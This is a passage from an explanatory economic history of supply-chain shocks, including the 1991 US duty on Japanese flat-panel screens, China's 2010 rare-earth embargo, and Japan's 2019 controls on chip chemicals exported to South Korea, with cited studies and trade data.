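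Perhaps the best argument for the agreement is that Micron, then a small company that made almost nothing but DRAMs, survived and is now the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can say whether it would have failed without the higher prices. If it would have failed, the agreement preserved a supplier that matters a great deal now, but computer makers paid heavily for it at the time.

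Three of those computer makers, IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard, founded a lobbying group in 1989. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices and kept the 20 percent target.

### A duty on screens that America did not make

The next case concerned active-matrix screens, liquid-crystal displays with a transistor at every dot. They were the most promising screens for colour laptops, and nearly all came from Japan. In July 1990 a group of small American companies that made or were developing flat screens filed a dumping complaint.

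A year later the Commerce Department set a duty of 62.67 percent on Japanese active-matrix screens. It calculated the figure from one large order, Hosiden's sale of screens to Apple for the Macintosh Portable, and applied it to every Japanese maker. It also set a duty of about 7 percent on electroluminescent screens, which American companies did produce and which were used mainly in medical and control equipment.

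Before the duties could take full effect, the International Trade Commission had to decide whether the imports had harmed an American industry. In August 1991 it ruled, by three votes to one, that they had. In the commission's *Certain High-Information Content Flat Panel Displays and Display Glass Therefor From Japan* (1991), the majority treated all high-resolution flat screens as one industry, so the lack of American active-matrix production did not settle whether the imports had caused harm. The majority argued that the main damage was lost investment. American companies could not win large orders without a factory or raise money for a factory without orders, and the majority believed that a fairly modest commitment from one big customer would have brought in other investors.

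The dissenter, Anne Brunsdale, asked whether the American company OIS would have won Apple's order if Hosiden had charged 62.7 percent more. Apple had testified that it dropped OIS in the first round, before discussing price with anyone, because OIS had "zero high volume manufacturing capability". Brunsdale also found that no American plant could make active-matrix screens in commercial quantities.

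The majority may well have been right about what OIS lacked. But a duty does not provide a committed customer, and Apple could not have bought screens from a factory that had not been built.

The duty applied to screens imported as parts but not to screens inside finished computers, so a company could avoid it by assembling its computers abroad. A 10-inch active-matrix screen cost about $2,500 to make in Japan in 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The duty on a screen valued at that amount would have been nearly $1,570.

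Computer makers moved production overseas. Apple arranged to build the affected laptops in Europe and Asia, and Hosiden stopped shipping screens to the United States and supplied its customers' foreign plants instead, as Tech Monitor reported. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that IBM was also moving its active-matrix models overseas (*Toshiba to Shift Some Production Back to Japan*, 1991).

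Toshiba started assembling laptops in Irvine, California, after the 100 percent tariff of 1987, because it could import the parts duty-free. Washington removed that tariff in August 1991, just as the screen duty came in. The new duty led Toshiba to announce in September that it would move assembly of one colour model back to Japan, but the screens had come from Japan throughout.

Probably few jobs were involved at first. One analyst predicted that thousands would be lost, but active-matrix screens were in barely 5 percent of laptops in 1991, and Toshiba said the move affected only a small part of its Irvine output.

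A 63 percent duty probably could not have supported an American screen factory even without the gap. Japanese manufacturers raised the share of usable screens coming off their production lines from 10 percent in 1991 to nearly 60 percent in 1993, and the cost of a 10-inch screen fell from $2,500 to just over $1,000. With the duty, a $1,000 screen would have cost about $1,630, while an American plant two years behind would still have been spending about $2,500 to make each one.

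The screen was the most expensive part of a laptop, so the duty on screens was large enough to justify moving an assembly line. A tariff on packaging film would be far too small to justify such a move.

### How the screen duty ended

Japanese screen makers and American computer companies challenged the ruling, and in December 1992 a trade court told the commission to consider the two types of screen separately. The commissioners split three to three on active-matrix screens in March 1993, which left the duty in place. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's second report under the same title (1993), OIS had by then told the commission that it did not associate itself with the other petitioners' arguments. Some other American screen makers that had welcomed the duty also changed their minds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *End of Tariff May Add Jobs in U.S.* (1993).

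The Commerce Department revoked the duty in June 1993, officially because a later review had found no dumping, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Electroluminescent Flat Panel Displays From Japan* (2000). Tech Monitor wrote that the protected industry could never have met a fiftieth of demand. Apple said it would move some PowerBook production from Ireland and Canada to Colorado, and Toshiba said it might bring about 100 jobs back to Irvine. The government turned to research grants for screen makers, starting with $25 million for a new consortium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Comes to Aid of U.S. Screen Makers* (1993).

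Laptop makers eventually got more suppliers. Japanese companies opened several new plants, and the price of an active-matrix screen fell from $1,200 in mid-1994 to $830 in early 1995. Firms in South Korea, Taiwan and Europe were also preparing to produce in volume. American companies remained far behind. An analyst quoted in Washington Technology's *U.S. Cedes Flat Panel Display Market to Asia* (1996) estimated that a newcomer would need $1 billion and at least three years to catch up.

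The smaller duty on electroluminescent screens lasted much longer, apart from a two-year break during the court case. One of the two American makers left the business anyway, leaving only Planar by 2000.

### The resin plant explosion of 1993

On 4 July 1993 a solvent tank exploded at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan, killing one person. The plant made an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic housings around chips. Sumitomo estimated that about 80 percent of all chips used this kind of resin.

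Memory prices rose almost at once. Tech Monitor reported that distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 earlier that week. Buyers expected a shortage and were bidding for finished chips before any chipmaker could have run out of resin. Small computer makers suffered most because they had few parts in stock. This resembles Marshall's example of the plasterers, except that the early profits went to people holding memory chips rather than to the remaining resin makers.

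The resin supply proved more flexible than the panic suggested. Other producers had been running well below capacity, and Sumitomo sought replacement supplies. In August, Tech Monitor reported that most chipmakers had enough resin for one or two months and that Sumitomo had a similar stock. It also reported that repairs could take six months or more. The plant was running again by early December, about five months after the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column then carried the chip industry association's announcement that there would be no shortage.

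A rough calculation suggests how chipmakers managed. Losing 60 percent of supply for five months removes three months of the world's normal use. If chipmakers and Sumitomo each had two months' stock, that alone would have covered the gap. If each had only one month's, the other resin makers would have had to raise their output by about 70 percent, unless chipmakers found ways to use less. Either way, the stocks gave more time to existing suppliers, which did not have to build a new plant and whose resin some chipmakers had presumably tested and accepted before the accident.

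Buyers of a component with only one supplier would not have had that help. If Sumitomo had made all of the world's resin, the same stocks would have lasted two to four months, and chipmakers would have had no resin for the rest of the five months.

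## China's 2010 rare-earth embargo and the search for other suppliers

In September 2010, during a dispute over some islands, Chinese customs offices began holding up shipments of rare earths to Japan. Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals that manufacturers mostly use in small amounts, especially in the strong magnets inside electric motors. Chipmakers need some of them too, although outsiders often don't know which elements go into which step, as Solís and Tagami point out in *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy?*

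The resin shortage of 1993 ended when one plant was repaired, but in 2010 buyers could not tell when China would resume shipments or whether it would stop them again. Two companies tried to supply rare earths from outside China. Molycorp, in California, went bankrupt in 2015, while Lynas, in Australia, survived with help from a Japanese state agency.

### Export quotas before the dispute

From 1985, China encouraged rare-earth exports by refunding the value-added tax on them (Wang, Cook and Teixeira, *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*). Chinese producers also benefited from low wages, loose environmental rules and large deposits. Their share of world output rose from 27 percent in 1990 to over 90 percent by 2008, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source, stopped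 producing in 2002.

The government then changed course, ending the refund in 2005, adding export duties in 2007 and repeatedly lowering its export quota. The early cuts probably had little effect on foreign buyers, since exporters used only 66 percent of the quota in 2008 and 53 percent in 2009. In July 2010, however, the government cut the quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent. That left the full-year quota almost 40 percent below 2009's, according to Vekasi (2018) in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*.

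Chinese officials said they wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution. Vekasi thinks it more plausible that they wanted to help Chinese manufacturers or gain leverage over other countries. An export quota keeps more material at home, so the price falls there and rises abroad. A foreign magnet maker can avoid the higher price by moving its plant to China.

### What happened at the ports

On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later, Japanese companies began to report that their rare-earth shipments had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some shipments resumed within days, but delays continued until mid-November.

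China denied there was a ban. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 companies, and all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported trouble. Some 45 percent said their goods had got stuck in the customs area, and 35 percent said customs had refused their export licences.

Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, doubted that Beijing had ordered an embargo. Japan imports most of its rare earths through four ports, and customs data cover six categories at each, which gives 24 figures a month. An embargo should have lowered all of them together, but 46 percent rose from August to September, and 17 percent rose from September to October. When imports of a product fell at one port, they also fell at another only about a third of the time.

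The September figures are weak evidence because the halt began late in the month and ships took several days to arrive. October is a better test, and five-sixths of the figures did not rise that month. Wang and colleagues add that the data combine cheap and valuable rare earths and might not show delays of a week or two. They also doubt that the July quota cut explains the timing, since traders did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October.

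Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, note that Japan normally imports such a small quantity of rare earths that one small ship, partly loaded with smuggled material, could meet much of its demand. A Japanese reporter they interviewed was sure that China's central government had given an order, but was not surprised that customs houses had carried it out differently. The reporter's account seems the most likely explanation, though nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it.

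The halt may have helped free the captain, but China made no progress on its claim to the islands. The halt also hurt factories in China that used Japanese parts containing rare earths. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, thinks these factories' complaints were an important reason it ended.

### The price spike and the rush for stocks

Prices hardly reacted at first but rose sharply about three months later, according to *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction*. China raised some export duties in January 2011 and extended its quotas to alloys of rare earths and iron by May. Dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, helps magnets withstand heat. Its oxide cost $91 a kilogram in January 2009 and $2,377 in August 2011, 26 times as much. Alfaro and colleagues report increases ranging from tenfold for terbium and europium to 45-fold for cerium.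 Prices then fell for several years before levelling off.

Stocks of resin had carried chipmakers through the 1993 shortage, but rare-earth stocks helped less because the companies that had them were afraid to use them. Gholz and Hughes write that Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, had stored a year's supply of magnet grinding waste. Recycling the waste had not been profitable at the old prices, but it was technically possible right away. Santoku's customers asked the company to build up a second year's supply instead of asking for the recycled material.

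Stockpiling was sensible for each customer, since nobody knew how long the restrictions would last, but together they took material off the market during a shortage. A government stockpile with clear rules for releasing it might have avoided the problem, if companies trusted the government to follow them.

### How buyers got by

Evasion was the quickest way around the restrictions. Beattie (2015) observes in *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* that Chinese companies evaded their own government's quotas with the same tricks they used on foreign trade barriers. Until 2011, for example, the quotas did not cover alloys of rare earths and iron. Japanese trading houses also bought through other countries. Laos had no working rare-earth mine, yet it appeared in Japan's import statistics for the first time in 2011. Japan's imports from Vietnam nearly quadrupled between 2009 and 2011,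 from 334 to 1,282 tonnes, before Vietnam was producing much of its own.

Japan also bought much less. According to Seaman, it imported 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2010 but only 6,100 tonnes in the first half of 2012, an annual rate 57 percent lower. A weak economy and the 2011 earthquake explain much of the fall. But magnet makers had also learned to recover up to 30 percent of the raw material they needed from their own production waste, and some glass makers had replaced cerium oxide with zirconium in their polishing powders.

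Redesigning magnets took longer. One method puts dysprosium at the magnet's surface instead of mixing it throughout, so the manufacturer needs less of it. Hitachi Metals announced magnets with less dysprosium in 2013, and Toyota announced one that avoided some of the scarcest rare earths in 2018. Some other savings were unrelated to the embargo. Gholz and Hughes note that the switch to LED lighting was already reducing demand for yttrium, which fluorescent lamps contain.

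Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japan avoided the worst of the damage, and that a supplier's market share is a poor guide to how much harm an embargo will do. They are right about 2010, but the market has changed. At the time, China had over 2,000 rare-earth mines, more than 300 of them illegal, and could not easily watch them all. Sanderson (2026) explains in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* that the industry now consists of two state-owned groups with strict production quotas. An exporter today would probably find it much harder to ignore an order from Beijing.

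### A burst of invention outside China

High prices give companies more reason to invent ways of using less of the rare earths. If a kilogram of magnet needs 50 grams of dysprosium oxide (an invented but plausible amount), a method that halves this would have saved about $2.30 per kilogram of magnet at the January 2009 price and $59 at the peak. Alfaro and colleagues tested whether companies responded to this incentive, and whether doing so helped them compete.

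They first measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was to the restrictions. An American survey, based partly on taking products apart, gave the amounts of five rare earths that the United States used in 2010. They combined this with prices and with data on which industries buy from which, and calculated

$$\text{Sensitivity}_s = \sum_e tr_{es} \times comp_e$$

Here tr is how much of element e industry s needs, including what is in the parts it buys, and comp is an expert score for how hard the element is to replace, from 0 (perfect substitutes) to 100 (no substitutes). An industry that needs dysprosium for motor magnets is therefore more exposed than one that needs the same amount of rare earths for nickel–metal hydride batteries, which lithium-ion batteries can replace.

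Alfaro and colleagues next collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. They used a language model to pick out the ones that made better use of rare earths or replaced them, and to match each to an industry. They then compared how patenting changed after 2010 in more and less exposed industries within the same region, using data from 2002 to 2018. This method removes the effects of anything that affected a whole region in a given year, such as a recession, and of lasting differences between industries.

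Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 percent over nine years. The export effect was strongest in Europe and Japan and too small to distinguish from zero in the United States. China's own exposed industries, which still had easy access to rare earths, showed no clear gain in patents or exports.

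There is convincing evidence that the embargo caused at least part of the increase in magnet patents. Electric cars and wind turbines were growing quickly in the same years and could have produced more patents anyway, but Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for total patenting, subsidies and foreign demand in each industry. They also found that the surge in new patents disappeared after 2015, when China lifted the quotas, although demand for electric cars kept growing. The patent count is less reliable. The language model included a patent for golf balls made with neodymium-catalysed rubber, which seems unlikely to have reduced dependence on China.

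The export result also shows only that exposed industries grew faster than others, and they might have grown faster still without the embargo. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which China is the only supplier of rare earths and taxes its exports. In the model, China gains a lot and other countries lose considerably if companies cannot change their technology, but those losses almost disappear if companies can. The model does not address how a manufacturer would get through the years before the new technology is ready.

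### Molycorp and Lynas

Molycorp took over Mountain Pass in 2009 and brought the mine back into production because prices were high. Lynas was developing a mine at Mount Weld in Western Australia and a refinery in Malaysia. The refinery started producing in 2013, when prices had been falling for over a year. Both companies also produced less than they had planned.

The ore at Mountain Pass made things harder for Molycorp. It is mostly bastnaesite, and a miner cannot dig up only the rare earths it wants. According to Sanderson's figures, cerium and lanthanum, which are usually in surplus, make up 82 percent of the rare-earth content of average bastnaesite. Dysprosium makes up only 0.03 percent, or about three tonnes in every 10,000 tonnes of rare earths, so Molycorp could never have done much about the dysprosium shortage. It also depended on selling plenty of cerium, just as glass makers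 were learning to use less.

Late in 2010 the Japanese trading house Sojitz agreed to a ten-year deal to buy about 8,500 tonnes of rare earths a year, nearly 30 percent of Japanese demand, from the Australian miner Lynas, according to Eco-Business' *Lynas seals Japan rare earth sales deal*. The final contract made that quantity a minimum, as *Lynas deals on Mount Weld* reported. In 2011 Sojitz and JOGMEC, Japan's state-owned resources agency, invested about $250 million in Lynas through a joint venture called Japan Australia Rare Earths.

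The purchase agreement gave Lynas a customer before it had a product, which made the project easier to finance. The agreement probably did not protect the company from falling prices, though. Reports of the deal give a quantity but no minimum price, and Lynas was soon in financial trouble.

The repayment deadline was probably the more important term of the loan. In 2019 Lynas still owed $147 million. Its Japanese lenders gave it ten more years, until 2030, to repay, in return for a stronger commitment to supply Japanese customers, Reuters reported. They also reduced the interest and required only nominal repayments of principal until 2025, according to Argus' *Lynas reaffirms priority RE supplies to Japan*. Without the extension, the debt would have come due in about 2020, leaving Lynas much less money to expand.

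JOGMEC could be patient because it had lent the money to secure rare earths for Japan. CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* explains that JOGMEC requires the owners of mines it finances to reserve part of their output for Japanese companies. If Lynas had failed, Japan would have lost its main alternative to China. Molycorp's private creditors had lent to earn a return and had no similar reason to keep a loss-making mine open.

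The two mines also had different ores, plants and managers, so the loan terms cannot fully explain their different outcomes. The Australian press partly credited Lynas's recovery to its chief executive, Amanda Lacaze. Still, the comparison supports the earlier argument that a promise to buy is not enough when the price can collapse. Lynas survived without a price guarantee because its lender absorbed part of the risk. Both mines now have price guarantees. Mountain Pass got one through a 2025 deal between its new owner, MP Materials, and the US government, and Lynas got one through a new Japanese contract in 2026.

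### Winning at the World Trade Organization

In March 2012 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada challenged China's export restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It was Japan's first WTO complaint against China. WTO rules generally forbid export quotas but make an exception for conserving resources that can run out, and China relied on that exception. In 2014 a WTO panel rejected the argument and found that China was using the quotas for industrial policy.

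In 2015, China replaced the quotas with export licences. It also replaced the export tax with a tax on the value of what companies mined, which does not single out foreign buyers. The WTO case had achieved its aim, but late, since prices had peaked in 2011. Beattie argues that the market did as much as the WTO to defeat the quotas.

The victory did not reduce China's share of refining, which is still about 90 percent. The complaint was about foreign buyers' access to Chinese rare earths, and the ruling did not require anyone to build a refinery elsewhere. If anything, better access to cheap Chinese supplies made a new refinery less attractive. The countries that brought the case wanted both low prices and new suppliers, but new suppliers needed high prices to survive, and Molycorp went bankrupt the same year the quotas ended.

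China also remained free to limit how much its companies mined and to merge them into a few state-owned groups. Sanderson finds that Chinese policy now encourages companies to export finished magnets instead of the rare earths inside them. That serves much the same purpose as the old quotas, because it keeps the more valuable manufacturing in China.

### How far Japan reduced its dependence

Japan is the usual example of a country that reduced its reliance on China. Solís and Tagami credit Japan with cutting China's share of its rare-earth imports from 85 percent in 2009 to 58 percent in 2020 by using less material and buying more from Australia and the United States. Other sources give quite different numbers, partly because they count different things. The most recent estimate in the table comes from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

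| What the figure measures | Date | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds and metals shipped directly from China, by weight | 2010 | 82% | Seaman |
| The same | First half of 2012 | 49% | Seaman |
| All rare-earth imports | 2009 | 85% | Solís and Tagami |
| The same | 2020 | 58% | Solís and Tagami |
| Imports described as rare-earth metals, by weight | 2024 | 63% | CSIS |
| All rare-earth imports | Early 2026 | 60–70% | RSIS |
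| Heavy rare earths only | Early 2026 | Almost all | RSIS |

China's 49 percent share of Japan's rare-earth imports in 2012 understates Japan's dependence on China. Vietnam supplied nearly 13 percent of imports in that period and Laos almost 2 percent. If all of that material originated in China, China's share would have been about 64 percent. Later figures may have the same problem. Vietnam supplied 32 percent of Japan's rare-earth metals in recent data, but CSIS finds that the Japanese company Shin-Etsu's refinery there may depend on Chinese material.

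Japan still depended heavily on China after China's share of its rare-earth imports fell to 58 percent. In a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of those imports by country, China's share alone contributes 3,364 points. That is less than half the 7,225 points it contributed in 2009, but still far above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Japan diversified its rare-earth imports more than the United States did, at least for a while. Vekasi calculated an index of import diversity that runs from 0, for complete reliance on one country, to 1. Both countries scored around 0.2 before the embargo. Japan's score later rose to about 0.6, while the American score rose and then fell back to around 0.4 in 2013 and 2014. Both countries faced the same quotas and price rises, so Vekasi concludes that Japan made the greater effort because China had threatened it directly. This is plausible,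 although Japan also had far more factories that needed rare earths, and purchases through Vietnam and Laos would have raised its score.

China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports can also fall because manufacturing has left Japan. Vekasi notes that some Japanese makers of products that depend on rare earths began moving production to China, as Chinese officials had hoped. A company that makes magnets in China no longer needs to import the raw material into Japan, but China can still require it to get permission to export the magnets.

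Japan made the least progress with heavy rare earths. The cheapest sources are clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners can extract the metals without crushing hard rock. Refining them elsewhere is expensive, largely because refiners must prevent pollution and protect workers. The market is also so small that Chinese producers could push down the price by raising their output. Tagami, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, argues that ordinary market support will not work here, and that governments should promise to buy a new refinery's entire output for a fixed period.

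Japan moved slowly toward other suppliers. The original Lynas deal did not solve the problem, and Sanderson finds that companies outside China produced very little dysprosium on a commercial scale until 2025. Argus reported that a later agreement gave Japan enough of Lynas's planned dysprosium and terbium to cover about 30 percent of its demand for heavy rare earths. A trade ministry official would not tell Argus how large that demand was, because "we don't want to let China know that".

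## Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip chemicals sold to South Korea

Nine years after China held up exports of its rare earths, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and screens. Korean chipmakers replaced most of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year, but they still depend on Japanese companies for the most advanced photoresist. Both chemicals fell under the same rule and went to the same customers, so comparing them gives some idea of what it takes to create a second source.

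### What the chemicals do

Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride, either as a gas or dissolved in water as hydrofluoric acid, to etch away layers of material on wafers and to clean them. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*, a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission, explain that the crude chemical is fairly easy to make by reacting the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid. Removing impurities such as arsenic, phosphorus and silicon is the hard part. Chipmakers deliberately add tiny amounts of elements like phosphorus to silicon to control how it conducts. Stray atoms from impure acid have the same effect in the wrong places, so the finished part works badly or not at all.

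Japan made less than 5 percent of the world's hydrogen fluoride, but Japanese media put its share of the kind used to etch chips at 70 percent. Its producers increasingly bought crude material from China and purified it. Suppliers describe purity by the number of nines. A "5N" chemical is 99.999 percent pure, with ten parts of impurity per million, while "12N" has one part per trillion. The Japanese producer Stella Chemifa advertises 12N or better, according to Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023), a study of how the restrictions affected Japanese suppliers.

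Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating on a wafer. Patterned light changes the parts it hits, and a second chemical washes those parts away, leaving a stencil for the next layer of circuitry. EUV resist is used for the smallest features, and its maker adjusts the recipe for each customer and each manufacturing process.

The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, is a heat-resistant plastic that can replace glass in flexible screens. It matters much less for AI chips.

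To qualify a new resist, a chipmaker describes what it needs, tests samples, and sends the best ones back to the supplier for refinement. This takes weeks or months. The supplier then needs several more months to show that it can make the resist consistently in volume. A chipmaker that changes supplier has to start again, even if the new resist has nominally the same formula. According to Taipei Times (2019), Tokyo Ohka Kogyo said it needed up to two years to develop a new resist. Buyers cannot cover the delay with a large stockpile, as they could with epoxy resin in 1993, because resist keeps for only three to six months.

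### A small trade with large exports behind it

Before the restrictions, Japan supplied more than 90 percent of Korea's imported photoresist and, by the Korean trade association's estimate, 93.7 percent of its fluorinated polyimide. Japan's share of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride was lower, about 42 percent in 2018, according to Jeong's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. Some sources give much smaller shares because they use broad customs categories that include ordinary polyimides and crude hydrogen fluoride.

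According to Goodman and colleagues, Korea bought about $33.6 million of the three chemicals from Japan each month and exported about $8.4 billion of chips and display parts that depended on them. The chemicals' cost was therefore about 0.4 percent of the value of these exports.

The $8.4 billion is an upper limit, since it assumes that all production stops. The restrictions covered only a fraction of the chemicals in those customs categories. The photoresist restrictions applied only to the EUV kind, and most chips then in production used older resists that Korean companies could still buy freely.

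### Licences, with no ban

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry (METI, the successor to MITI) announced two changes. From 4 July, exporters of the three chemicals needed a separate licence for each contract with a Korean buyer, instead of one bulk licence that covered repeated shipments for about three years. The second change removed Korea from Japan's "white list" of trusted countries with effect from 28 August, according to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019). CISTEC (2019), a Japanese centre that advises on export controls, pointed out at the time that this removal did not add to the goods that needed individual licences.

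Korean companies worried about how long the licences would take. The standard limit was 90 days, and approval was uncertain. METI announced the first licence on 8 August. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan’s Application of Export Controls* (2019) lists three later approvals for EUV resist, which took 30 to 40 days, and two for hydrogen fluoride gas, which took 50 to 90. Liquid hydrogen fluoride took longest. Stella Chemifa got the first approval for it in November, and its rival Morita Chemical had to wait until 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*.

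The two governments disagreed about the motive. Japan told the World Trade Organization that it had found "inappropriate" exports to Korea and that Korean officials had avoided talks on export controls for three years. It called the change a return to normal procedures. Korea's deputy trade minister called it "purely strategically planned" (Raja, 2019, *Korea brings complaint over Japan’s export controls to General Council*). Seoul saw the licensing requirement as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

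Japan had some evidence of problems with Korea's export controls. Korean records listed 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods since 2015, including hydrofluoric acid, which can be used to make the nerve agent sarin. CISTEC also noted that Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tonnes of Japanese hydrogen fluoride to China in 2018. But the chipmakers had Seoul's permission and sent the material to provinces where they had factories, and Japan never published the details of the cases that had alarmed it. Japan's chief cabinet secretary also mentioned a "lack of trust" after a G20 summit had failed to produce "satisfactory solutions", Associated Press (2019) reported. This makes it unlikely that the decision was only about export controls.

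Korea filed a WTO complaint in September 2019 and took Japan off its own list of trusted trading partners a week later. When Korea requested a panel in 2020, Japan relied on the WTO's national security exception, according to The Japan Times (2020). The two countries settled before any ruling, so the WTO never decided whether a country may use that exception to restrict ordinary chip chemicals.

### Korea learns to purify its own hydrogen fluoride

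South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride averaged $5.6 million a month in 2018. They fell below $1 million in July 2019 and to almost nothing in August. Imports from Taiwan rose, but only to $2.6 million a month, and at least one Taiwanese producer appeared to have a Japanese parent or partner.

Korean producers moved quickly, but some of their work had begun before the restrictions. In August 2019, Soulbrain, which already supplied Samsung and SK Hynix, was building a plant to match the purity of Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Mizuho Bank cites reports that Soulbrain was producing 12N hydrogen fluoride in volume by January 2020. Another Korean company, SK Materials, began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas at 5N purity in June 2020.

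Mizuho Bank argues that Korean chipmakers had known about the risk since at least 2011, when an earthquake in Japan disrupted their supplies, but two obstacles had discouraged earlier action. Japanese producers were reluctant to build plants in Korea because they feared losing their technology. Chipmakers also had to stop a working production line to test a replacement, which seemed hard to justify while imports were arriving on time.

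South Korea spent about $67 million on Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, while its chip exports were worth about $7.7 billion a month, so a year's supply cost as much as a little over six hours of exports brought in. Even if the chemical had been free, the savings would hardly have justified halting a production line for long. A tariff would have changed the bill by a few million dollars, but the threat of a complete cutoff put the chip exports themselves at risk.

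The new plants did not end Korea's dependence on foreign material. A researcher at the Korea International Trade Association told Jeong that Korea had largely moved from buying purified Japanese hydrogen fluoride to importing an intermediate product from countries such as China and processing it at home. China supplied 82 percent of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports in 2022 ($176 million of $215 million), up from 63 percent in 2018, according to OEC, a trade-data site. As Korea diversified away from Japan, these imports became more concentrated by country, rising from about 5,050 to about 6,860 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

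Korea already depended on China indirectly, because the Japanese purifiers had also relied on Chinese material, so its direct dependence now is less alarming than it looks. But Korea has gained a second source only for purification, and a Chinese export ban could still leave the purifiers with too little raw material.

### Photoresist kept arriving

Korean buyers rushed to stock up on photoresist in July 2019, when imports from Japan rose to $45 million, nearly double the usual monthly amount. Imports fell to $29 million in August, but the trade grew after that. In the table, the hydrogen fluoride figures for 2018 and 2020 come from Jeong, and the first photoresist figure is twelve times the monthly average given by Goodman and colleagues. The other figures come from Asia Economy.

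| Korean imports from Japan | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | $67 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| Photoresist, all kinds | about $300 million | $328 million | $367 million |

Most of that photoresist never needed an individual licence. Samsung avoided the licences for EUV photoresist by buying it from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture with the research institute IMEC. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) cites press reports of this arrangement and finds clear signs of it in the customs data. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began making EUV photoresist in South Korea in 2021.

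Korea also looked for non-Japanese suppliers. The American company DuPont announced in January 2020 that it would develop and produce EUV resist in Korea. DuPont had stopped research on EUV resist several years earlier, and Goodman and colleagues had estimated that a company in that position would need several years to catch up. Mizuho Bank found that Japanese firms had the whole world market for EUV resist in both 2019 and 2021.

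Another possible rival was Inpria, an Oregon startup that made resist from tin oxide instead of the usual polymers. Samsung and SK Hynix had both invested in it, but Jang reported in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'* that JSR then bought the company. The Korean chipmakers' potential second source now belonged to their existing Japanese supplier.

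Polyimide caused the least trouble. Japanese exporters did not apply for a licence until mid-September, and approval took about 15 days. Korean companies, including Kolon Industries, later developed their own versions.

### Measuring the effect

Raw import figures can mislead because so much else was happening. The memory market slumped in 2019 and the pandemic followed. Makioka and Zhang, economists at RIETI, a research institute linked to Japan's trade ministry, tried to isolate the effect of the licences with monthly trade data from January 2018 to May 2021. Slightly simplified, their equation is

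$$\ln(\text{exports}_{kht}) = \beta_q \,\text{Treat}_{kh} + \alpha_{kt} + \alpha_{ht} + \alpha_{kh} + \epsilon_{kht}$$

In this equation, k is the country buying from Japan, h is the product and t is the month. Treat equals one for a restricted chemical going to Korea and zero for everything else. The three α terms remove anything that affected all of a country's purchases in a given month, anything that affected a product everywhere, and any lasting tendency of a country to buy a certain product. β measures how far restricted sales departed from the expected pattern in each quarter q, compared with early 2018. The comparison products came from the same broad chemical categories as the restricted chemicals.

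For hydrogen fluoride, β was −3.44 in the third quarter of 2019. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means a fall of 96.8 percent ($e^{-3.44} - 1$). An earlier version of the study by Makioka and Zhang (2023) had put the fall at 87.9 percent. To check that the result was not due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination. The real fall was well outside the usual range of those results, and it lasted into 2021.

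No clear fall was found in South Korea's imports of photoresist or polyimide from Japan. The photoresist result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the controlled resist made up less than 1 percent of its customs category by weight. Its share by value might have been as much as a quarter, since EUV resist costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, against an average of $150 for Korea's photoresist imports from Japan. Even so, growth in ordinary resist could easily have hidden a drop.

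The value of Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose by an estimated 947.5 percent in the same quarter. These imports had been worth only about $1 million a quarter in 2018, so the increase was perhaps $9 million. Almost all of it came from a higher price per kilogram, as one would expect if Samsung had started buying EUV resist there.

Makioka and Zhang also found that Korea's imports of Dutch and German chipmaking machines fell by more than 97 percent that quarter. They suggest that chipmakers paused orders because they were unsure of getting the chemicals. The slump in memory chips may also explain part of the fall, since Korea specialises in memory and the slump would have reduced its orders more than other countries'. Korea's industry ministry said in October 2019 that it had no reports of damage to production.

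### Why only one chemical changed hands

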